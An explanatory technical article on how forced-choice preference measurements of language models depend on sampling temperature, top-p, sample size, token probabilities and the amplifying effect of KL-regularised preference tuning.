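# How sampling temperature and post-training shape the preferences measured in language models

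## How repeated choices become a preference score

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers try to measure what these models prefer by testing which of two events a model favours, how regularly it does so, and whether its choices fit a single ranking. They usually use a forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of the listed options, normally by answering with a single letter. They ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that go to one option to estimate its choice probability, which is the probability that the model picks that option over the other under a given prompt and settings.

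The count depends on whatever leanings the model has, the settings of the random draw that produces each answer, and the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant. The easiest way to see where the settings and training affect the score is to follow one question from the prompt to a published result.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described a procedure that later studies have copied closely. They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 one-line descriptions of states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

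### From a prompt to a letter

The prompt lists one outcome as Option A and another as Option B, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". Language models handle text in units called tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of the two letters is a token. When the prompt ends, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

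$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model follows the instruction, A and B hold nearly all the probability between them, and only the difference between their logits counts:

$$P(A)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

That difference, called the logit gap, equals the natural log of the odds of A against B, so its unit is the nat. The probability of choosing A is 50% at a gap of 0, about 73% at 1, about 88% at 2, and 99.3% at 5.

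Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out such a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability. For two answers, it peaks at 0.69 nats when the split is even and falls to 0.33 nats at 90–10 and 0.06 nats at 99–1.

The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, then draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the logits unchanged. The software returns only a letter, so an "A" that had a 55% chance looks the same as an "A" that had a 99.9% chance. Anyone who sees only the letters has to repeat the question to tell them apart.

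The researchers ran each prompt ten times, then swapped the order of the two outcomes and ran it ten more times. An outcome's score against the other is the share of the twenty answers that chose it, so scores move in steps of five percentage points.

Swapping the options guards against position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label rather than its content. For example, when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever of the two was labelled A. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a sign of indifference when the format forbids a tie, and averaging over the two orders turns it into 50%. They found similar habits in other close comparisons, with GPT-4o leaning towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Their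 main evidence for this interpretation is that averaging over both orders made the choices of many models much easier to fit with a single ranking.

That is decent evidence that the habit has little to do with the outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent between them, because a bias towards the letter A would produce the same improvement if it decided the answer whenever the model's preference was weak. The distinction doesn't affect the score. Choosing A ten times in each order gives 50%, and so does choosing at random on every call, although the underlying logits are very different.

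### From counts to utilities

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about twenty times each. The procedure starts with a random selection of pairs, fits a provisional ranking, and then adds pairs whose outcomes are close together in that ranking and have appeared in few comparisons. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report a total of 8,965 pairs, about 7% of those possible.

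A random utility model ties the counts together. Such a model gives every option a value plus some random noise, and the option with the higher total on the day wins. The paper uses the version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome $o$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. If the draws for two outcomes are independent, the lead of $x$ over $y$ follows a bell curve too. Its mean is $d=\mu(x)-\mu(y)$, and its standard deviation is $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$. The model picks $x$ whenever that lead is above zero, which happens with probability

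$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve: it gives the share of the curve that lies below a given point. With both variances at 1, a difference of 1 between the means predicts that $x$ wins 76% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 92%. A fitting program adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predictions lie close to the observed shares. The fitted mean is what the literature reports as the model's utility for an outcome, though doubling every mean and every standard deviation would leave all the predictions unchanged. (Refitting GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at other temperatures gave means that correlated above 0.99.)

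To check the fit, the researchers hold back some pairs and measure how often the fitted utilities correctly predict the model's majority choice. GPT-4o reached 92.0% on this test, against 50.3% for a baseline that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip. The score depends only on which option got the majority, so a 55–45 split counts the same as a 100–0 split.

The same method has worked in other studies. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied it to GPT-5.1 using 144 classroom scenarios. The model was asked about all 10,296 pairs at temperature 1.0, ten times each, with five trials in each order. The fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the observed preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 Thurstone fits passed a threshold of 85% on held-out pairs.

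Researchers with access to the model's probabilities don't need to count repeated choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) normalises the next-token probabilities of the answers and fits a Thurstone model to them, with every variance fixed at the same value. This keeps information that is lost when only a single answer letter is recorded, but the fitted curve is otherwise the same, and people interpret it the same way.

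### Confidence and cycles

*Utility Engineering* reports two trends across models that bear on what a one-sided answer shows. The paper orders the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam used as a stand-in for scale.

Average confidence is the share of answers on the majority side of a pair, averaged over all pairs. A 90–10 split counts as 90%, and an even split counts as 50%. Mazeika and colleagues report 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin-flip baseline. The baseline exceeds 50% because twenty flips seldom split evenly, and the more common side averages about 59%. Confidence rises with scale. They take this as a sign of emerging completeness, but concede that decisive answers could still be "merely random arrangements".

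Confidence is only a loose match for completeness. Preferences are complete when, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that was indifferent between the outcomes in every pair would therefore have perfectly complete preferences but an average confidence near the minimum. The format also can't show when a model has no view on a pair, which would make its preferences incomplete, because the model must print a letter either way. Rising confidence shows that larger models answer more one-sidedly across both orders, but treating this as greater completeness is an interpretation.

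The other trend concerns transitivity, the requirement that an agent which prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ also prefers $x$ to $z$. The researchers sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often the three preferences formed a cycle. The rate dropped below 1% for the largest models, whereas deciding each preference by a fair coin flip would produce a cycle one time in four. Cycles would also be common if training had only fixed an arbitrary answer letter for each pair. The directions of the large models' choices therefore form something close to a ranking, and Autenrieth's 99.78% transitivity for GPT-5.1 is consistent with this.

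Researchers still dispute how well a single ranking can explain a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models repeated forced choices from four sets of 50 items, using four wordings and presenting the options in both orders. They tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If $i$ usually beats $j$ and $j$ usually beats $k$, then $i$'s win rate over $k$ should be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. The violations were too large to be sampling noise around one ranking. In a set of moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

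Their test assumes the same kind of noise for every option. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate the stricter condition, but it cannot produce a circle like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. The two studies also asked about different things. Kayaks and asteroids are easy to rank, but 50 variations on one dilemma are not, so the findings of few circles in the first case and systematic inconsistency in the second can both be right.

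### Three meanings of one percentage

Suppose a model picks $x$ over $y$ in 80% of calls. The safest conclusion is the preference direction, meaning which option the model chooses more often (here, $x$). Accuracy on held-out pairs and the rate of preference cycles depend only on this direction, so they would be the same if the model picked $x$ in 60% or 100% of calls.

The 80% measures how often the model chooses $x$, not how much more it values $x$, although people also read it as preference strength. A shopper takes $101 over $100 every time, and also takes a million dollars over $100 every time, so the same frequency can reflect very different gaps in value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about comparisons by human raters, which "may hide intensity of preference". A Thurstone fit converts frequencies into distances between utilities, but only by assuming that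 closely valued options produce mixed answers.

The 80% may instead describe a population. A model learns from text by many people, and if four fifths of them would choose $x$, a model that imitates them faithfully would answer $x$ about 80% of the time, and the number would not reflect any single preference. *Utility Engineering* uses percentages this way in a later experiment. For each question, the researchers simulated six citizens with profiles from US Census data and recorded the share who voted for each option. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce those shares as its probabilities for the two letters, so a 67% probability for A represents four votes out of six.

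Chawla and colleagues think something similar happens without anyone intending it. They describe a model as a collection of perspectives absorbed from authors and annotators with incompatible values, where each answer comes from one of those perspectives. When they fitted a mixture of rankings to Gemma 4 31B's choices, they needed effectively one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. They claim only that the choices look as if several rankings had produced them. Under this account, a model that chooses $x$ 80% of the time could have one ranking that favours $x$ and holds most of the weight, and another that favours $y$ just as firmly.

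### The training between the text and the answer

After its first round of training, a language model is a base model, which can only predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually has three stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them. In preference tuning, they train it on comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and this model then scores the first model's output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains.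 In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the training of the open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in that order.

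Each stage of post-training changes the model's weights, so it can also change the logits of A and B and the counts that depend on them. *Utility Engineering* lists only chat models, all of which have been post-trained. Its trend in confidence therefore compares post-trained models with each other, and cannot separate the effect of scale from the effect of post-training on the spread of their answers.

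When GPT-4o chose between money and a car, with the money listed first, it answered "A" at both $3,000 and $10,000. Only swapping the order of the options revealed that the two answers had different causes. Swapping detects position bias, but it can't show whether a model that answers "A" in 100 calls out of 100 values one option much more, values it slightly more, or was trained in a way that suppressed the alternatives.

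## What temperature, top-p and sample size do to a choice frequency

A model that leans only moderately toward one option can still give the same answer a hundred times, because the software that samples its answers has settings, chiefly temperature and top-p, that can exaggerate the lean. A small sample can also be unanimous by chance. Both effects are easy to calculate, so anyone who knows the settings and the sample size can work out how much of a published percentage these effects could explain.

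### Temperature divides the gap

Dividing both logits by the temperature $T$ divides the gap between them by $T$ as well, so the choice probability becomes

$$P_T(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

The table gives the result for four gaps, the largest of which is about the size that researchers have measured in some post-trained models.

| Logit gap in favour of A (nats) | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
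|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 99.995% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 5 | one B in 72 billion answers | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| 14 | no B in practice | one B in 1.2 million answers | 99.9% |

The gap and the temperature enter the formula only as a ratio, so very different gaps can produce the same percentage. A gap of 0.5 at temperature 0.2 and a gap of 5 at temperature 2 both give 92.4%. A percentage published without its temperature therefore can't be converted back into a gap. If the temperature $T$ is known and the percentage is below 100, the gap is $T\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the percentage written as a fraction.

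A temperature of T also raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 1.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on machine learning, gives the same rule for longer lists of tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, without changing their ranking.

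If option A is more likely than option B at one temperature, it is more likely at every temperature, provided that the choice takes a single token, because temperature divides both logits by the same positive number. Raising the temperature moves A's share towards 50%, and lowering it moves A's share towards 100%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit as the temperature falls to 0, so it returns A every time, whether the gap between the logits is 14 nats or 0.01.

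This guarantee applies to a single prompt. Published scores often average over several prompts, and the guarantee can fail for an average. Suppose an outcome leads by 5 nats when the prompt lists it first and trails by 1 nat when the prompt lists it second. At temperature 1, the model chooses it 99% of the time in the first order and 27% in the second, for an average of 63%. Greedy decoding gives 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%. With two orders, lowering the temperature can remove the average lead in this way but can't reverse it.

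With three wordings of a question, lowering the temperature can reverse the measured preference. If an outcome leads by 5 nats under one wording and trails by 0.5 under the other two, it is chosen in 58% of all answers at temperature 1 and 38% at temperature 0.2. At temperature 1, the one large gap outweighs the two small ones, but at 0.2 each prompt gives nearly unanimous answers, so the average is close to a majority vote among prompts.

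Results differ between prompts often enough for this to matter. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles such as loyalty and fairness. The violations were divided into six levels of severity, giving 30 combinations of model and level. In 26 of these, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking of the principles or the places where no ranking existed, so in at least one pair of principles, the one whose violation was more often judged worse must have changed.

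### Top-p can delete the losing answer

Top-p works on probabilities instead of logits. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, deletes the others, and rescales what remains to 100%. People use it to keep very unlikely words out of long texts. When a model chooses between two letters, top-p may delete the minority answer.

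If the gap between two answers is 1.5 nats in favour of A, the model answers A 82% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, the effective gap rises to 2.5 nats and A's share rises to 92%. Adding a top-p of 0.9 at that temperature removes B entirely, because A alone already exceeds the required 90%. Every call then returns A, however many are made, even though the model would answer B in 18% of calls at temperature 1.

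At temperature 1, the same top-p would have changed nothing. A's 82% falls short of 90%, so the software needs B to reach the total and keeps both letters at their original probabilities. With only two options, top-p is all or nothing: it deletes the minority answer once the gap reaches

$$T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two options and a top-p of 0.9, the less likely option is never sampled once the log-odds between them at temperature 1 reach 2.2 nats. Sampling at temperature 0.6 lowers that threshold to 1.3 nats, so an option that would be chosen 79% of the time at temperature 1 is chosen 100% of the time, as is any option with a stronger preference.

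The worked case depends on the software applying temperature before the top-p cutoff. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, lists temperature first, then a related filter called min-p, then top-p, then the draw. But there is no common standard. According to Debian's manual for *llama-server*, part of the llama.cpp software that many people use to run models on their own machines, the default is to apply top-p and min-p first and temperature last. Top-p then applies to the original 82% and keeps both letters, and the temperature of 0.6 raises the 82% to 92%. The same three numbers, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9, therefore produce unanimous answers in vLLM and mixed answers in llama-server. *Concept Deep Dive*, a guide to these settings from the model developer Mistral, also warns that their order affects the final distribution.

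By default, llama-server uses a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05. Min-p removes any token whose probability is less than 5% of the most likely token's. Someone who runs a forced choice with these defaults will therefore never see a minority answer that has less than about 5% probability, however many calls they make. Setting top-p to 1 and min-p to 0 turns both filters off.

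### Whether the two letters hold all the probability

The two-option formula also assumes that the model gives tokens other than A and B negligible probability. If those tokens have more probability than that, a smaller share of calls returns a usable letter, but the odds between A and B don't change, because the other tokens cancel out of the ratio.

The assumption is least safe at high temperatures, which make every unlikely token more probable at once. Suppose that A leads B by 2 nats, and that each of 100,000 other tokens sits 20 nats below A. At temperature 1, those other tokens hold about 0.02% of the probability in total. At temperature 2, they hold about 77%, and most calls return neither letter. Real models do break down in this way. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT-4o produced erratic and nonsensical responses above a temperature of 1.8. The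 last column of the table above is therefore best read as describing only the calls that return A or B. In vLLM, users can restrict sampling to a list of allowed tokens, which is applied before the temperature. If the list contains only the two letters, the assumption holds by construction.

At temperature 1, recent models put nearly all their probability on the options they are offered. Wasson and colleagues labelled two options "1" and "2", told the models to respond with only a number, and added up the probabilities of the two labels. The total averaged 99.99% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, 98.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 98.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, which can hardly have affected their results because the totals were already so close to 1. These are averages, though, and a prompt that invites a refusal could produce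 a quite different total.

### What ten out of ten can show

A researcher who sees only the sampled answer letters has to estimate the probability of each answer from how often it appears. Even a unanimous count leaves that probability uncertain.

If a model answers A in ten calls out of ten, the natural estimate of its rate of choosing A is 100%, but the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval extends down to 69%. A model with a true rate of 69% would give ten A answers in a row about 2.5% of the time, since $0.69^{10}\approx0.025$. This lower limit rises slowly as unanimous runs get longer. The table converts each limit into the smallest logit gap consistent with it at temperature 1.

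| Unanimous answers | Lowest true rate in the 95% interval | Smallest gap at T = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 0.8 |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 100 of 100 | 96.4% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.6% | 5.6 |

The gap has no upper limit in any row because of saturation: differences in preference strength no longer change the count once it reaches 0% or 100%. A gap of 2 nats produces ten identical answers 28% of the time, a gap of 5 nats 94% of the time, and a gap of 14 nats almost always. To have a 95% chance of seeing the minority answer at least once, a researcher would need about 450 calls at a gap of 5 nats and about 3.6 million at a gap of 14.

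Counts short of unanimity also have wide intervals. Eight out of ten is compatible with any true rate between 44% and 97%, so it doesn't settle which option the model chooses more often. Sixteen out of twenty narrows the range to between 56% and 94%. Mazeika and colleagues collected twenty answers per pair, ten with the options in each order, and the two orders can have different true rates. A unanimous pair in their data therefore puts the rate for each order above 69%, not 83%. A fitted ranking draws on thousands of pairs, which makes up for some of the noise in any one of them, so the interval matters most when someone quotes a single comparison.

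These intervals assume that each call is an independent random draw. At temperature 0, the software returns the leading letter every time instead of drawing one at random, so ten identical answers contain about as much information as one. Ten answers of A show that A leads but not by how much, and the table above does not apply to them.

Repeated calls at temperature 0 sometimes give different results. Sun and Zhang saw the probabilities for GPT-4o's answers shift between runs of the same prompt at temperature 0, and suggested that the internal workings of OpenAI's service might be responsible, without identifying a cause. One well-known mechanism is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In standard arithmetic on most machines, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds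 first. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one call to the next, which slightly changes the logits. A provider may also update the model or move a request to different hardware.

A change of that size can alter a single-letter answer only if the two logits were almost equal, so occasional disagreement at temperature 0 is weak evidence of a near-tie. This inference doesn't hold for longer answers, because a near-tie over an unimportant early word can change the rest of the text.

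### When the model reasons before it answers

Many models now write out some reasoning before they commit to an option. Temperature then acts on every token of the reasoning as well as on the final letter, and the guarantee that it never changes the leader no longer holds. The probability of answering A becomes an average over all the texts $r$ that the model might write first:

$$P_T(A)=\sum_r P_T(r)\,P_T(A\mid r)$$

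The text a model writes before choosing affects the choice as a separate prompt would, and temperature changes how often each text occurs. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model choosing between a kayak and a bicycle begins by discussing price 55% of the time and usefulness 45% of the time. It chooses the kayak 60% of the time after discussing price but only 5% of the time after discussing usefulness, so it chooses the kayak in 35% of all answers. At temperature 0.2, it begins with price 73% of the time and then chooses the kayak about 88% of the time, which raises the kayak's overall share to 65%. With greedy decoding, it begins with price and chooses the kayak on every call.

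The greedy answer here appears in only a minority of samples at temperature 1. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and the resulting chain of reasoning can reach a different answer from most sampled chains. A study that switches from temperature 1 to temperature 0 to remove noise may therefore report the opposite preference if its models reason before answering. With single-letter answers, the switch would preserve which option is preferred but lose the size of its lead.

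### Reading the probabilities instead of counting letters

If a model's interface returns token probabilities, most of the sampling problem goes away, because the logit gap is the difference between the log-probabilities of A and B. A researcher can then distinguish a gap of 5 nats from a gap of 14 with one call instead of several hundred sampled letters, and can use the formula at the start to calculate the choice probability at any other temperature.

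Sun and Zhang worked out how much this saves when the model writes a few words before its answer. They define the pivot token as the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. "Model choice" is the option that this token names, and "model belief" is the set of probabilities that the options had at that position, rescaled to add up to 1. Model belief also varies from run to run, because the words before the pivot vary. Sun and Zhang prove that the two measures have the same long-run average if the software samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. Given the words already written, the chance that the model names an option equals that option's probability at the pivot, so averaging over all possible openings gives the same result for both measures.

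The two measures differ in how fast they approach that average. Writing $b$ for an option's model belief in a run, the variance of the choice splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{choice})=\operatorname{Var}(b)+\mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]$$

The first part comes from differences in the opening words. The second comes from the random draw of the pivot token, and reading that token's probabilities instead of sampling it removes this part. If the answer is the first token, there are no opening words to vary, so a single call gives the exact probability.

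To measure the saving in practice, they had GPT-4o shop for diapers. It could buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices, at temperature 1. A typical answer began "I would choose" and then named a brand, with the pivot at the sixth token on average. GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when it was cheaper than Huggies, but only about half the time at 34 cents.

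Averaged over the prices, the variance was 0.1109 for model choice (the sampled answers) and 0.0046 for model belief (the answer probabilities). Counting answers would therefore take about 24 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy, and about 96% of the variation in the answers came from the random draw of the brand name alone. Using probabilities also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate how strongly price affected the choice. Getting within 5% of the full-data value with 95% confidence took 16 runs per price with probabilities and 383 with answers.

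They give an example of why the extra detail matters. If a price cut moves the probability of Pampers from 49% to 51%, greedy decoding switches brands, and the model looks very sensitive to price. If the cut moves it from 1% to 49%, greedy decoding still returns Huggies, and the model looks indifferent to price, although the probability has moved 24 times as far as in the first case.

The study used GPT-4o's own behaviour over 1,000 runs as its benchmark, so it tested how efficiently the model's choices can be measured. It did not test whether real parents would choose the same way. The factor of 24 is also specific to this task, where most answers opened with one of a few stock phrases.

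Sun and Zhang then took the prompt with Pampers at 31 cents and varied the temperature from 0 to 1.8. Below 1, counting answers overstated the share of Pampers, the leading brand, while the average of the probabilities stayed near its value at temperature 1. Above 1, the shares became more even under both measures, especially in the counts. The interface reports the probabilities before temperature is applied to the brand name, but they still moved because temperature had already changed the preceding words, and the probabilities at the pivot depend on those words. Away from temperature 1, neither measure is sure to recover the model's original distribution.

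Software can return probabilities from before or after temperature is applied. By default, the current version of vLLM returns them from before temperature and penalties. The older version returned them from after, so at a temperature of 0.5 it would have shown a log-probability gap of 2 nats as 4. The two conventions agree at a temperature of 1, which Wasson and colleagues used for every model they reached through a commercial interface.

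Reading probabilities helps much less when the model reasons at length before answering. By the time it prints its letter, the answer often already appears in the reasoning, so the letter's probability is close to 0 or 1 in every run. The term $\mathbb{E}[b(1-b)]$ is then close to zero, and the researcher learns no more from the probability than from the letter. Almost all the uncertainty comes from which reasoning the model happens to write, so measuring it requires sampling the reasoning many times. Sun and Zhang add two obstacles: a service may hide the reasoning, and reasoning that weighs several options may have no clear pivot. Asking for the decision first avoids the second obstacle but measures the answer the model gives without reasoning.

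### The first token and the written answer

First-token probabilities can also favor a different answer from the one the model goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using 414 multiple-choice survey questions on public issues and shuffling the options ten times. For the first-token measure, they took the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply. For the written answer, they let the model finish and used a trained classifier with 99% accuracy to identify the chosen option.

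The most probable option letter disagreed with the model's written answer on up to 66% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, and on 13% for the largest. Refusals caused a good part of the disagreement. The smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but even then one letter had a higher probability than the others. Other replies opened with a word such as "Sure". In both cases the letters held little of the probability, so the top letter was only the most likely of several unlikely openings.

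A format example made the first-token measure more misleading. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model chose C about 85% of the time by that measure, but its written answers were spread much more evenly. Someone who looked only at the first-token probabilities would have mistaken the example's effect for a strong preference for C.

Those models are now old, and this specific failure seems to have become less common. Wasson and colleagues measured totals of 98% to nearly 100%, so the first token would rarely be "Sure" or a refusal. The models might still answer differently after reasoning, which Wasson and colleagues switched off in all five to obtain the probabilities. They acknowledge that models allowed to elaborate have reached different conclusions.

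Researchers can also turn a model's scores into a distribution over answers in more than one way. Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, compared the results of several methods with the choices of 302 people in a game about describing coloured shapes. Some methods matched the overall pattern of human answers and others did not, although all used scores from the same model. Researchers who report "the model's probability" should therefore state how they calculated it, just as they should state the temperature when they report a frequency.

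Commercial services limit which of these measurements are possible. When Wasson and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2026, they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it did not provide token probabilities. For the commercial models they included, they worked from a short list of the most likely tokens: five for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, eight for Grok and twenty for Gemini. They ran Llama 4 themselves and could read its whole distribution. A short list is enough for close choices, but in a very one-sided choice the losing label may be missing from it. Its probability can then be no higher than the lowest one listed, so researchers can calculate only a minimum gap between the two labels.

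Without token probabilities, researchers have to count answers. Raising the temperature can make a rare answer frequent enough to appear in a feasible sample. At a gap of 5 nats, B appears in about one call in 150 at temperature 1 and one in 13 at temperature 2, if the model's output is still coherent at the higher temperature. If the service also fixes the temperature, researchers can only make more calls, and a hundred identical answers at temperature 1 indicate only that the gap is somewhere above 3.3 nats.

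## How post-training concentrates probability on one answer

Post-training can turn a mild disagreement among the people who rated a model's answers into a logit gap large enough to produce a hundred identical answers. This happens because of the objective developers set for preference tuning, whose best solution has a simple formula.

### The optimum of preference tuning

In RLHF, training raises the probability of every answer $y$ to which the reward model gives a high score $r(y)$. Training on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. If $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability for an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's, training maximises

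$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned distribution has moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this divergence.

To find the best distribution, take the derivative with respect to the probability of a single answer and set it to zero, using a constant $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

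$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, the log of the ratio equals $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are compared, the constant cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as log-odds:

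$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

If the two answers are the letters A and B, the left side is the gap between their logits. It equals the gap before tuning plus $1/\beta$ times the difference in reward.

Engineers choose $\beta$, and their choice affects the measured preference. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between A and B, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.2. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the tuned model's log-probability gap is 2 nats, and it picks A 88% of the time. At 0.05, the gap is 4 nats and A's share is 98%. The annotators, their ratings and the reward model are identical in both cases. Anyone who reads the percentage as preference strength would still conclude that the second model has a stronger preference for A. In a random utility model, the change would appear in the scale parameter.

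$\beta$ divides rewards the way temperature divides logits. Unlike temperature, it does not scale the reference model's contribution to the gap, and it is fixed once training ends.

The training setting $\beta$ can also decide which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case with two good answers that score 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model favours the lower-scoring one by 1.9 nats. The two are equally likely when $\beta$ is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. Counting only responses that give one of these two answers, the formula gives the lower-scoring one 56% at a $\beta$ of 0.15 and 35% at 0.10. In the simulation, the more likely answer also switched between those two settings. The direction of a measured preference can therefore depend on a training setting too, when the reward and the reference model favour different answers.

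### From an 80–20 split to a million to one

Developers usually fit the reward model to annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first. If 80% of annotators prefer $y$ and 20% prefer $y'$, the difference is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this difference into the formula for the optimum, which holds for DPO as well as RLHF. With a share $p$ of annotators behind an answer, the tuned probability is

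$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$, so tuning raises the annotators' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576 to 1, a gap of 13.9 nats. A researcher would need millions of calls to have a good chance of seeing the answer that a fifth of the annotators preferred.

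The table shows the majority answer's share at the optimum for other splits, again with an even reference.

| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98.3% | no minority answer in practice |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | no minority answer in practice |

The model's answers match the annotators' shares only when $\beta$ is 1. At the usual settings, a model that picks an option 98% of the time could reflect a 60–40 split or a near-tie among annotators. An exact tie would remain a tie, because a reward difference of zero is still zero after dividing by $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model settle on one of two synonyms even when people have almost no preference between them. Under their formula, this happens only if the annotators or the reference model favor one synonym at least slightly.

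They also give a reason why some amplification could be welcome. In the dataset they trained on, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. If a fifth of the labels are mistakes, a model that always gives the majority's answer filters them out, as a majority vote would. But the formula gives the same result if that fifth reflects real disagreement.

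The formula describes the exact optimum, but real training runs stop before they reach it. It also covers only answers that the reward model has scored, and few annotators have ever rated a choice between a kayak and a bicycle. A tuned model's gap on such a question comes from what it generalised from other ratings, so the formula explains how very large gaps can arise but doesn't predict any particular gap.

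### Preference collapse

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the reference model has little influence on a question where preferences split 80–20. It would have to favour the minority answer by a million to one for the trained model to give both answers equal probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, found that reference models do favour one answer that strongly in some pairs.

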